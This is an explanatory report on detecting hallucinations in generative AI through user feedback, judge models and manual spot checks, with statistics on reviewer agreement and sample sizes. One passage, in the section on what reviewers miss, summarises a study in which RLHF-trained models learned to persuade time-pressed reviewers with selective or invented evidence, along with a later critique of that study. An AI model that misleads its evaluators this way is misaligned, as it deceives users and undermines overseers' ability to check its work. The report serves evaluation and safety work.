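# Detecting hallucinations in generative AI with user feedback, automatic evaluation and manual spot checks

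## What counts as a hallucination and what each of the four methods can see

A hallucination is a claim that a generative AI system states as fact but that is false or not supported by the evidence the answer should rest on. Chatbots, search summaries and support assistants get their text from a language model, a program that writes by predicting which words are likely to come next. The resulting statements are often true, but the model produces false ones in the same way. Teams that run these systems look for hallucinations in four ways. They collect ratings and error reports from users (explicit feedback), watch what users do next for signs of trouble (implicit feedback), score answers with software, usually a second language model (auto-evaluation), and have people verify a sample of answers (manual spot checks).

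In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding tool, found they were logged out whenever they switched devices. One who wrote to customer support got an email from "Sam" saying that Cursor was "designed to work with one device per subscription as a core security feature" (quoted by eWeek from a Reddit post). Sam was a bot and had made up the policy (Goldman, 2025, *A customer support AI went rogue*). The story spread through Hacker News and Reddit, and some customers cancelled. A cofounder then acknowledged the false reply and said the company was investigating a bug that logged people out.

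The email's wording did not reveal the error. Plenty of software companies limit devices, and a true email about such a limit would read the same. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes a clearer example, in which a widely used chatbot confidently gave three different wrong titles for one researcher's dissertation. At most one of them could have been right, so the confident tone was bound to mislead at least twice.

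A system log would also miss the error. It typically records that a question arrived, how many seconds the model took to return text and that an email went out, and in a case like Sam's all of those steps succeeded. A crash can trigger an error code, but a false sentence doesn't, because no step in sending the email compares the sentence with the company's real login policy. To detect the error, somebody has to add that comparison and supply the evidence it needs.

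### Which evidence counts

Much of the disagreement over the word "hallucination" is about what a model's output should be checked against. OpenAI defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements, so the output is checked against facts about the world. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) defines them more narrowly as mismatches with the evidence the model was supposed to use, and treats truth about the world as a separate matter.

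Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, give an example where the two standards lead to opposite judgements. A model receives a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a user asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summaries would probably call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who studies general question answering would call it correct. Liu and colleagues propose that evaluators always state what counts as true for the task, what information the model was given, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. The definition at the top of this section covers both standards, so anyone using it still has to specify these things.

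In practice the choice depends on how the system works. A grounded answer is meant to rest on supplied documents or tool results, so a checker can compare it with them. An open-domain answer comes without supplied evidence, so the checker has to find some. In another example from Liu and colleagues, a model names Haruki Murakami as the 2023 Nobel laureate in literature. Nothing in the exchange reveals the mistake, so the checker has to look up the prize records, which list Jon Fosse. *Hallucination detection for LLM apps*, a guide from Langfuse, which sells monitoring software, rates the grounded case as by far the easier one, provided that the system stores the evidence with the answer.

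Different errors in grounded answers need different checks. The most obvious error is contradicting the source. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that even people who had already travelled could get the reduction if they applied within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to an Air Canada page that ruled out claims after travel. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal described the exchange in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, and ordered the airline to pay $812.02. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of the chatbot, so it may not have been generative AI, but a document check should find this kind of mismatch.

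An answer can also add something that the source neither supports nor rules out. On 28 May 2026 a Munich court granted an injunction against Google over its AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results. Vetrugno recounts in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that one overview had wrongly described a publishing house as running subscription scams. PPC Land reports that one of the court's reasons was that the overviews contained claims found in no source.

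Additions are harder to classify than contradictions because some of them are true. Langfuse recommends treating unsupported and false claims alike, because an application that promises grounded answers cannot verify the extra material. Liu and colleagues are more lenient. They label a claim "unknown" if the reference source neither confirms nor refutes it, and count only false claims as hallucinations. The two rules can produce different hallucination rates from the same answers. The stricter rule seems better for grounded answers, since a customer reads a support reply as the company's official position and cannot tell which sentences came from a document.

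An answer can also repeat its source faithfully when the source is wrong. *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation* (Qi, Gui and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an album titled "1989" that appears as "1988" in the source document. A summary with "1988" is a hallucination under the definition used here, but comparing it with the document won't reveal the error, and the fix is to correct the document. A strict document check will instead flag a summary with the correct title, "1989". A team that sees many of these cases should count them separately, or it will spend its time adjusting a model when the problem is an out-of-date help page.

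Many papers, including *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), call contradictions of the source "intrinsic" hallucinations and additions to it "extrinsic". But *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) uses "extrinsic" for a failure to recall facts that were in the model's training data, which is a different thing to measure. The phrases "contradicts the source" and "adds to the source" are longer but less ambiguous.

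### Claims and answers

A claim is the smallest statement in an answer that can be true or false by itself. Sentences are too coarse a unit because one sentence can contain both true and false claims. Liu and colleagues give the example of a news article in which a company reports quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion, below the $2.3 billion that analysts expected. A sentence in a model's summary states that the company "exceeded analyst expectations" with revenue of $2.1 billion, which gets the revenue right but the comparison wrong. Another sentence states that the chief executive praised strong performance, when in the article she was explaining a shortfall. Of the three claims they check, two are false.

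An answer can be split into claims in different ways, and the choice affects the result. The split must preserve hedges, because "X is likely true" is a different claim from "X is true". An abstention, in which the system replies that it does not know, makes no claim about the matter and so is not a hallucination. A system could therefore reach a perfect score by never answering.

The usual rule for whole answers is that one hallucinated claim is enough to make the answer hallucinated. Liu and colleagues and Langfuse both adopt it. There are therefore two hallucination rates, the share of claims and the share of answers, and they can be far apart. If each claim has a probability *p* of being hallucinated, independently of the rest, then an answer with *n* claims contains at least one hallucination with probability

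1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 0.5% of claims are hallucinated and errors are independent, the chance that an eight-claim answer contains at least one hallucination is 1 − 0.995⁸, or about 3.9%. For a 20-claim answer, it rises to about 9.5%. A team that changes its prompt to get fuller replies can therefore see its response-level hallucination rate double, even though each claim is as reliable as before.

Assuming that errors are independent is convenient but often inaccurate, because a model that misreads a document may get several claims wrong in the same answer. If bad claims always came in pairs, the claim-level rate of 0.5% would produce bad answers only 2% of the time. A published rate is therefore nearly impossible to interpret unless readers know whether it is per claim or per answer.

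### A worked example

This example and its numbers are invented. A company runs a support assistant that answers customers' questions from the company's help pages. It gives 100,000 of these document-based answers a week, and 4,000 of them contain at least one hallucination. The response-level base rate, meaning the share of all answers that contain a hallucination, is therefore 4%. A real company would not know this rate, but the example sets it so that readers can see how close each method comes to it.

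Now suppose that some detection method goes through every answer and flags the ones it finds suspect, with these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hallucinated answers | 3,200 | 800 | 4,000 |
| Sound answers | 4,800 | 91,200 | 96,000 |
| Total | 8,000 | 92,000 | 100,000 |

Sensitivity, the share of hallucinated answers that the method flags, is 3,200 of 4,000, or 80%. Specificity, the share of sound answers that it leaves unflagged, is 91,200 of 96,000, or 95%. Precision, the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated, is 3,200 of 8,000, or 40%. Most flags are false alarms because there are 24 sound answers for every hallucinated one, so even a 5% error rate on sound answers produces 4,800 flags. Counting every flag as a hallucination would give a rate of 8%, twice the true rate of 4%.

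Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If the same method checks a worse assistant, one that hallucinates in 20,000 of 100,000 answers, it flags 16,000 of those answers and 4,000 of the 80,000 sound ones. Precision rises to 80%, although the method has not improved. As a team fixes its assistant and errors get rarer, a larger share of the flagged answers are false alarms.

Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for these measures. A method that never flags anything classifies 96% of the assistant's answers correctly but finds none of the 4,000 bad ones.

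### What has to happen before each method registers an error

Explicit feedback requires a user to notice the error and then report it through a dedicated control, such as a thumbs-down or an error form. Its sensitivity is the share of errors that users notice multiplied by the share of noticed errors that they report, so it cannot exceed either share. Noticing is harder than reporting because people mostly ask questions whose answers they do not know. The chatbot's reply to Moffatt linked to the correct policy, but Moffatt still relied on the wrong one in the reply. The Civil Resolution Tribunal found this reasonable because a customer has no reason to suspect one part of a company's website more than another. Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chat in February 2023, twelve weeks after the conversation. A representative only then conceded that the wording was misleading and noted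 the problem so that the airline could update the chatbot.

Implicit feedback doesn't require users to report a hallucination, but they still have to notice it and react in a way that the system records, such as by rephrasing the question, correcting the answer or giving up. A user who believes a false answer behaves like a satisfied user. Moffatt booked a flight on the day of the chat, so a dashboard that counted bookings after chatbot conversations would have recorded the exchange as a success.

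Auto-evaluation does not depend on users noticing errors. It usually uses a judge model, a language model instructed to decide whether an answer or claim is correct or supported. The judge needs the right evidence and has to read it correctly. In Langfuse's product, for example, an evaluator aimed at a single recorded step receives only the data stored with that step, so if the retrieved documents are stored with a neighbouring step, the judge can't check the answer against them. Even a judge that has the help page will approve an answer that accurately repeats outdated information from it. How often judges misread the evidence they do have needs to be measured.

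A spot check catches an error if the answer falls into the sample and the reviewer notices it. In the invented company, a random sample of 500 answers would contain about 20 hallucinated ones, and no reviewer would see the other 3,980 or so hallucinated answers that week. Spot checks are therefore useful for estimating how common hallucinations are but weak at catching individual ones. Reviewers also miss errors, but they can ask the billing department whether the help page is still right, which a document comparison cannot do.

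Auto-evaluation and spot checks need only answers, which a team can generate from test questions before release. Langfuse advises running a judge against known correct answers before each change ships, then judging a sample of live traffic. It says 5 to 10 percent is usually enough to follow the trend, which would be 5,000 to 10,000 answers a week for the support assistant. Both kinds of feedback need users. A pilot with staff or a few customers can provide some feedback early, though staff who know the policies will notice errors that customers would believe.

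These methods don't necessarily stop a false answer from reaching users. Langfuse's scores, for example, arrive after the reply has been sent. To block a reply, the application needs to run a separate check while handling the request. For Sam's email, that check would have needed access to Cursor's actual login policy.

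## Checking answers by hand

Teams measure the other methods against human labels, the verdicts that reviewers record in a spot check. To work out how many errors a judge model misses, a team must already know from another source where the errors are. Any mistake in the labels therefore carries over into whatever the team measures with them.

### The reviewer's procedure

The team first draws a simple random sample by listing every answer from the period and letting a random number generator choose, so that each answer has the same chance of selection. Reviewing only the answers that drew complaints would turn up more errors per hour, but it wouldn't show how common errors are among the rest. A team can also sample by the judge model's verdict, as long as it corrects for this afterwards. For each answer, the reviewer needs the question, the earlier conversation and the documents that the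 assistant retrieved.

The reviewer splits the answer into claims before looking anything up, which makes it harder to skip a claim that the evidence doesn't mention. The reviewer then searches for evidence on each claim without seeing the judge's verdict or another reviewer's labels. For a grounded answer, the reviewer needs the supplied documents as they stood when the assistant replied. For an open-domain answer, the reviewer should record which source settled each claim. The date of the answer also matters. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study that the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC, journalists judged each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it, so later developments did not count against it.

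The reviewer then labels each claim "supported" if the evidence backs it, "contradicted" if the evidence conflicts with it, or "unverifiable" if the reviewer finds no evidence either way. In a grounded answer, an unverifiable claim counts as a hallucination. In an open-domain answer, the label may only mean that the reviewer didn't find the right source, so it is safer to report those claims separately.

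The next step is to rate the severity of each error. The EBU separated minor inaccuracies that "would not materially mislead the reader" from significant ones that could, and a support team can use the same test. The team should also allow "don't know" as a rating so that reviewers don't have to guess.

A second reviewer labels a share of the sample, perhaps a quarter, without seeing the first reviewer's labels. That share has to include answers that the first reviewer passed, so that the second reviewer can catch errors the first one missed. If the two disagree, they compare their evidence, and if they still can't agree, a third person decides. The team should keep the original labels, because an agreement score is only meaningful if it is calculated from labels made before the discussion. If the same disagreement keeps coming up, the team should add a rule to the written instructions to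 cover it.

This example applies the procedure to one answer from the invented support assistant. A customer asks whether annual plans are refundable. The help page reads: "Annual plans: refund available within 30 days of purchase, to the original payment method. Allow 5 to 10 working days." The assistant replies: "Yes, you can get a refund on an annual plan within 60 days of purchase. The money goes back to your original payment method in 5 to 10 working days, and you will get an email when we send it."

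| Claim | Help page | Label | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual plans are refundable | Same | Supported | |
| The customer has 60 days from purchase | 30 days | Contradicted | Significant |
| The money goes to the original payment method | Same | Supported | |
| It takes 5 to 10 working days | Same | Supported | |
| The customer gets an email | No mention | Unverifiable | Minor |

Two of the five claims are hallucinated, so the whole answer counts as hallucinated and gets the severity rating of its worst claim. A customer on day 45 would expect money that the company doesn't owe. If the billing team confirms that the email does go out, that claim is true but still unsupported, and someone should add it to the help page.

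Another reviewer could reasonably merge the first two claims into one ("refundable within 60 days"). This would raise the claim-level rate for this answer from 40% to 50% without changing the verdict on the whole answer. Reviewers therefore need to use the same list of claims if they want to compare claim labels.

### How far reviewers agree

When hallucinations are rare, two reviewers can agree on most answers even if they often disagree about which ones are hallucinated. Suppose two reviewers label the same 100 answers from the assistant. Each flags four as hallucinated, but they have only two of those in common. They agree on 96 answers (the two that both flagged and the 94 that neither did). The first reviewer would also agree on 96 with someone who marked every answer sound without reading any.

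Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement *p*ₑ that would arise by chance if both reviewers kept flagging at their usual rates but picked the answers at random:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Each reviewer flags 4%, so by chance both would flag the same answer 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16% of the time and both would pass it 0.96 × 0.96 = 92.16% of the time. These add up to *p*ₑ = 0.9232, so kappa is (0.96 − 0.9232) / (1 − 0.9232), or about 0.48. Kappa is 0 for the reviewer who read nothing, and it would be 1 for perfect agreement.

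Kappa depends on how common errors are, so scores from samples with different error rates don't compare well. If half of the answers had been bad and the reviewers had still agreed on 96 of 100, kappa would have been 0.92. When errors are rare, small changes in the flags can also change kappa a lot. If the two reviewers had shared three flags instead of two, it would have been 0.74. A team is better off publishing the counts with the score, and double-labelling more than 100 answers if it can.

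Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to three or more reviewers. For each answer, it uses the share of reviewer pairs that agree. With three reviewers and a yes-or-no label, either all three pairs agree or only one does. The average of these shares replaces *p*ₒ, and *p*ₑ is calculated from how often the group as a whole used each label.

Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, used this measure on real conversations. Their data set, AuthenHallu, contains 400 dialogues between people and chatbots, each with two questions and two answers. Three trained annotators independently labelled the first 200 dialogues and reached a Fleiss's kappa of 0.591, which is commonly considered moderate agreement. The lead annotator settled the disagreements, and one annotator then labelled the other 200 dialogues alone. The annotators marked 251 of the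 800 answers (31.4%) as hallucinated.

If the annotators used the hallucination label about as often in the first half as in the finished data set, chance agreement was 0.314² + 0.686², or about 0.57. A kappa of 0.591 then implies an observed agreement of about 0.82, which means that the three annotators split two to one on about a quarter of the answers. For the dialogues that only one annotator labelled, nobody knows which answers the three would have disagreed on.

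Some of the difficulty probably comes from how hallucination is defined. In one dialogue, a user asked how to make amphetamine, but the model described what amphetamine is. The annotators labelled this a hallucination because the reply didn't match the request, even though such a reply can be entirely true. They put 85 of the 251 hallucinated answers in this "input-conflicting" category. Leaving out all 85 would lower the hallucination rate from 31.4% to about 21%, although some of them may also contain false claims.

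The 31.4% figure is dated, since the conversations are from April to August 2023. It also doesn't come from a simple random sample. Ren and colleagues kept only English dialogues with exactly two exchanges, dropped topics that were mostly story or code writing, and then chose the most typical dialogues from each remaining topic. Trained people probably still disagree when labelling open-ended answers, even though the models have changed.

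Ren and colleagues also asked six open-weight models to find the hallucinated answers among the 800. The prompts were zero-shot, meaning they included no labelled examples, and supplied no documents to check against. Sensitivity ranged from 28% to 72%, and precision from 54% to 63%. The best model, Qwen-3-32B, had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity) of 63.9%. Majority votes among three or five models did no better than the best single model. Much stronger models exist now, but the human annotators averaged an F1 of only 73.8% when scored against one another in pairs, so even a perfect model would have lost points where the official label was doubtful.

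### How many answers to check

At the invented assistant's rate of 4%, a random sample of 400 answers should hold about 16 hallucinated ones. A team that finds exactly 16 will estimate the rate at 4%, but it could have drawn a lucky or unlucky sample, so it needs an interval as well. A common choice is the Wilson interval, where *p* is the share found in the sample, *n* is the sample size and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

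[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.04 and *n* = 400, the interval runs from about 2.5% to 6.4%. The team can rule out a rate of 10% but can't tell 3% from 5%. If it finds 11 hallucinated answers one week and 20 the next, chance alone could explain the difference.

Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many checks, because the width shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. Checking 1,600 answers instead of 400 narrows the interval to about 3.1% to 5.1%. The total number of answers the assistant gives hardly affects the width, so a sample of 400 would be almost as informative for a service that gives a million answers a week.

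These intervals apply to answers. Four hundred answers with five claims each contain 2,000 claims, but errors cluster within answers, so treating the claims as independent would make the claim-level rate look more certain than it is.

A sample may contain no errors even if the true error rate is above zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* answers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. Finding no errors in 300 answers therefore means, with 95% confidence, that the rate is no higher than about 1%. An assistant that gives 100,000 answers a week could still hallucinate in about 1,000 of them.

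Checking a sample of 400 answers catches only 0.4% of the week's hallucinated answers, and checking everything isn't realistic. If each answer takes ten minutes to check, the 400 take about 67 hours, and all 100,000 would take more than 400 people working full time.

### What reviewers miss

The arithmetic so far assumes that reviewers notice every error in front of them. To test this, researchers plant errors and count how many people find. *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen*, a study of AI-assisted student writing, reports that 639 participants caught on average 54% of 12 planted errors, which included fabricated citations and conclusions that did not follow from the evidence. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that physicians did worse in a study by Biro and colleagues, catching about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted patient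 messages.

If the support company's reviewers notice only half the errors, they will find 8 of the 16 in their sample and estimate the rate at 2%, with an interval of about 1.0% to 3.9%. The true rate of 4% lies outside that interval, which accounts only for chance variation in the sample. Missed errors also weaken the rule of three, since finding none in 300 answers would bound the rate at about 2% instead of 1%. A team can plant errors to estimate how many its reviewers miss and then scale up its estimated error rate, though planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

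This gets worse when errors are rare. Psychologists call the tendency to overlook rare targets the low-prevalence effect, and have mostly studied it with images such as X-rays and luggage scans. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of trials with a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too, despite their training.

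Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became more inclined to answer that nothing was there, but they did not reliably get worse at telling targets from everything else. Professional experience made no reliable difference. Most of the low-prevalence conditions had targets in 2% to 5% of trials, a range that includes the support assistant's 4%. Smaller studies reported larger effects, which may be a sign of publication bias. The studies tested visual search, so it is uncertain how strongly the effect applies to checking facts in text.

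Adding more reviewers does not necessarily help, because they all get used to errors being rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous "blasts" and others. When 10% of the images were blasts, the students missed 51% of the blasts on average, and majority votes among seven students missed even more. If each of three reviewers independently spots an error with probability *q*, the majority spots it with probability *q*³ + 3*q*²(1 − *q*), which is less than *q* whenever *q* is below one half.

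Epping and colleagues then tried remedies in a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling app. Blasts made up 20% of the images that needed labels. The app mixed in images with known answers and gave feedback on those. When blasts also made up 20% of the known images, individuals missed roughly 35% to 40% of the blasts among the images that needed labels. Raising the share of blasts among the known images to 50% reduced misses but increased false alarms.

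Asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels also helped once the researchers pooled the responses. They corrected each probability *p* to a new value *f* with

ln(*f* / (1 − *f*)) = α ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) + β

where they fitted α and β to the images with known answers, first for each worker and then for averages over nine workers. With 20% blasts in the feedback, this brought misses down to about 9%, with about 3% false alarms. Correcting individual workers alone was not enough, and left the pooled labels missing more than half of the blasts.

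A spot-check team could borrow this by mixing in answers with known verdicts, half of them bad, and asking reviewers how confident they are. It would still have to recheck every flag, because a 3% false alarm rate would flag about 12 of the 384 sound answers in the support company's sample, nearly as many as the 16 real errors. However, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting planted cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each case. The proportion of bad answers may matter, because Caruso and colleagues found a stronger shift towards answering "nothing there" when people got feedback after every trial, which kept confirming that targets were rare.

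Reviewers can also become stricter or more lenient over time. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorting items without feedback broadened a category as it became rarer. If an assistant improves, reviewers might similarly start to flag trivial flaws, which would hide the improvement. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a small study at one institution, evaluators of AI answers instead became more lenient and accepted speculative content as "good enough". They also reported being overloaded, and relied on length, formality and the number of citations. Putting some of last quarter's answers back in the queue, without marking them as repeats, would show whether the same reviewers still give them the same labels.

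The rule about hiding the judge's verdict is based on evidence from another image task. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, participants looked for target letters in images where a simulated model had drawn boxes around supposed targets. The more accurate the model was, the more often they accepted a box around the wrong letter. If reviewers respond to a judge model's verdicts in the same way, they will copy some of its mistakes into the human labels, and comparing the judge with those labels will overstate its accuracy.

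Fluent wrong answers can persuade reviewers who are short of time, even when they see no automatic verdict. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave 35 reviewers three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a passage. The model argued for its answer, and the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), too long for most people to read closely in that time. The researchers tested the same model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Reviewers approved 41% to 47% of the wrong answers before this training and 65% to 70% after it, depending on the set-up. The trained models had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

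The second half of that result is in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed for a correct answer. The model that scored the answers didn't see the story, so training could reward little except sounding right. When they fixed these faults in one of the set-ups and switched to a newer model, its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the problem disappeared. They did not repeat the human study. Their criticism concerns what the training did, so it doesn't affect the earlier finding that hurried reviewers approved more than 40% of wrong answers even before RLHF. Wrong answers were common in that experiment, too, so rarity can't explain why reviewers missed them.

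The practical remedy is to give reviewers enough time and require them to point to the passage that backs a claim before marking it "supported", so that a well-written argument isn't enough by itself. Reviewers also need expertise to know which sources to trust. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, it presented lines from a satirical radio segment as evidence. The Radio France journalist who reviewed the answer for EBU recognised the programme as satire, but someone who only checked whether the words appeared in the source might have passed it. Yet the physicians who missed most of the planted errors were also experts, and even an expert's correct verdict has no effect if managers release the product anyway.

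### A large review by journalists

In the EBU and BBC study, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries checked AI assistants' answers by hand, working in 14 languages. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, they put 30 news questions, based on real audience searches, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. One broadcaster worked in two languages, so there were 23 sets of 30 questions for four assistants, or 2,760 possible answers. In all, 271 journalists rated 2,709 of them, about ten each, without knowing which assistant had written each one. They also rated 353 answers to questions of local interest, which are not included in the main figures.

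The journalists scored accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, editorializing (adding a slant that the source lacks) and context. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and context at 14%. The 45% is not a hallucination rate, because an answer could fail for giving no sources or too little background even if it made no false claim.

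The factual accuracy figure, which excludes the separate question about quotations, is the closest to a hallucination rate. Adding up EBU's counts for the four assistants gives 464 answers with significant inaccuracies, or 17%, and another 840 with minor ones. Including the minor ones almost triples the rate, to 48%.

The ranking can reverse depending on whether a team cares more about true answers or about answers readers can trace to a source. Gemini did worst overall, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, mainly because of sourcing. On factual accuracy alone, it had the fewest significant problems, at 14% compared with ChatGPT's 20%, although it did worst on quotations.

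Results also varied by question. Leaving sourcing aside, 48% of the answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue, compared with 9% of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Because the core set had only 30 questions, the 2,709 answers are not an independent sample of everything people ask. The usual formula gives the 45% figure a margin of error of about two percentage points, which is too narrow for news questions in general.

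To keep ratings consistent, the organisers gave the journalists written and video briefings and examples of minor and significant issues. Project teams then rechecked every significant issue for clear evidence and correct classification. The methodology doesn't describe a similar recheck of all the answers that journalists had passed, so the process was better at removing false alarms than at finding missed errors. It also gives no agreement score, so readers can't tell how often two journalists would have rated the same answer the same way.

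The assistants were already changing in 2025 and have changed since. In the BBC's own ratings, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in its earlier study, published in February 2025, to 37% in the later one. The EBU concluded that the method took so much of journalists' time that it would need further development before anyone could use it as a regular benchmark.

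## How automatic evaluation checks an answer

Automatic evaluation follows much the same procedure as a human reviewer, but software does the splitting, searching and labelling, so a team can check thousands of answers a day. Most checkers for long answers break the response into small units, retrieve evidence, judge each unit and combine the verdicts, according to *ElementCheck* (2026), which compares several of them.

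### One answer, step by step

This pipeline can also check the refund answer from the previous section, which gave the customer 60 days instead of 30 and promised an email that the help page doesn't mention.

First, a language model turns the answer into a list of claims. Each claim has to make sense alone, because the checker may see it without the rest of the answer. For example, "The money goes back to your original payment method" becomes "Refunds on annual plans go to the customer's original payment method". Models do this well on encyclopedic text. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims extracted from 15 responses by hand. One claim misstated the response, and another 13 needed the surrounding text to make sense.

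Next, the software fetches evidence. For the refund answer, it can load the help page that the assistant used. If a document is long, the software first splits it into chunks. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) describes a checker that uses chunks of 15 sentences and picks the five most relevant ones for each claim. Mistakes at this step cause false alarms later. For example, if the search returns the page on monthly plans, the judge will find no support for a true claim about annual plans.

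A judge model then decides on each claim. An instruction for the support assistant might read:

> You will receive a help page and one claim from a support reply. Use only the help page, even if you know more about the subject. Copy the sentence most relevant to the claim, or write "none". Explain in one sentence how it compares with the claim. Then give a verdict: "supported" if the page backs every part of the claim, "contradicted" if it conflicts with any part, and "unverifiable" otherwise.

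For the claim about 60 days, the judge should return something like this:

```
{
  "quote": "Annual plans: refund available within 30 days of purchase",
  "reason": "The claim gives 60 days and the help page gives 30.",
  "verdict": "contradicted"
}
```

The quote and the reason come before the verdict so that the language model, which writes from left to right, can draw on them when it gives the verdict. Biswas and Vernier describe a similar design at Datadog, a monitoring software company, in *Detecting hallucinations with LLM-as-a-judge*. Their judge lists every disagreement between the answer and the source, with a quote from each. Sometimes the reason it writes shows that there is no disagreement after all, so the form lets it relabel the entry as an agreement. Strict output formats can also interfere with reasoning, so Datadog lets the judge write freely in a first call and has a smaller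 model copy the result into fixed fields in a second.

Finally, ordinary code combines the verdicts. Two of the five claims fail, so the whole answer fails, which is the same result the reviewer reached.

Small error rates on claims add up at this last step. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects 2% of sound claims, each independently. A sound answer with five claims then has about a 9.6% chance of being wrongly flagged (1 − 0.98⁵). Of the 96,000 sound answers the assistant gives each week, the judge would flag about 9,200, more than twice the number of hallucinated answers.

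### Choices in setting up the judge

The verdict can be a yes or no, a label such as "contradicted", or a score. With a score, the team can move the cut-off later, either to catch more hallucinations but raise more false alarms, or to raise fewer false alarms but miss more hallucinations. But a judge's "7 out of 10" has no fixed meaning until someone compares the judge's scores with human labels.

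The wording of the prompt also shifts the balance between sensitivity and precision. Biswas and Vernier of Datadog ran GPT-4o with two different prompts on 2,700 human-labelled answers from RAGTruth, a collection of grounded answers. Their own prompt had a sensitivity of 83% and a precision of 79%. A prompt from another company, Patronus AI, had a sensitivity of only 68% but a precision of 91%. Datadog prefers its own prompt, which has the higher F1 score, but a team that blocks every flagged answer might well prefer the Patronus AI prompt because fewer of its flags are wrong.

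A judge can also rate the whole answer at once. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared this with judging each claim separately, using four sets of human-labelled summaries. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a model retrieved documents to answer from.) The paper scored each method by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, for which guessing gives 50%. GPT-4o averaged 73.0% when it judged claims and 76.6% or 77.4%, depending on the prompt, when it judged whole summaries. The claim and whole-summary prompts differed in other ways too, so these figures don't isolate the effect of splitting a summary into claims. Several small detectors did better with claims. MiniCheck-Roberta-L, for example, averaged 68.8% on claims and 62.5% on whole summaries. Judging each claim also has the advantage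 of showing which sentence needs fixing.

Before release, a team can write its own test questions with a reference answer for each. The judge then only has to check whether a response agrees with the reference answer, without searching for evidence. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which compares 16 detection methods, used this approach to label the responses in its tests. GPT-4o-mini received the question, the accepted answers and any known wrong answers, then labelled each response as correct, hallucinated or an abstention. Live questions come without reference answers, so the judge needs other evidence.

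### Comparing a grounded answer with its source

The cheapest way to compare an answer with a document is to use an entailment model, a small classifier that takes two texts and predicts whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. With the help page as the first text, the model should label the 60-day claim a contradiction and the claim about the email neutral.

Most training data for such models uses premises of one or two sentences, but real source documents are much longer. In *Developing a Reliable, General-Purpose Hallucination Detection and Mitigation Service*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe how Microsoft trained a model on longer documents, partly with labels from GPT-4. They combined it with a detector that marks individual suspect words and another that looks for names and other entities missing from the source. The entity check is easy to build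 but limited, because new entities accounted for only 5% of the hallucinations in 34 summaries that people had annotated.

Vectara, which sells software for grounded answers, trained the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) for this one task. HHEM scores a summary against its source from 0 to 1, and Vectara counts anything below 0.5 as a hallucination. The open version, HHEM-2.1-Open, has 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while most judge models have billions. In tests by Tamber and colleagues, several of whom work at Vectara, it averaged 65.8% balanced accuracy on whole summaries and 67.1% on claims, ahead of some language models many times its size.

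HHEM did worst on FaithBench, which contains ten summaries of each of 75 articles. It scored 52.6% on whole summaries, hardly better than guessing. But the articles were chosen because detectors, including HHEM, often disagreed on them, so the figure overstates how badly HHEM does on ordinary text. Vectara's public leaderboard, which ranks models by how often they hallucinate in summaries, now uses a commercial version of HHEM that these tests did not cover.

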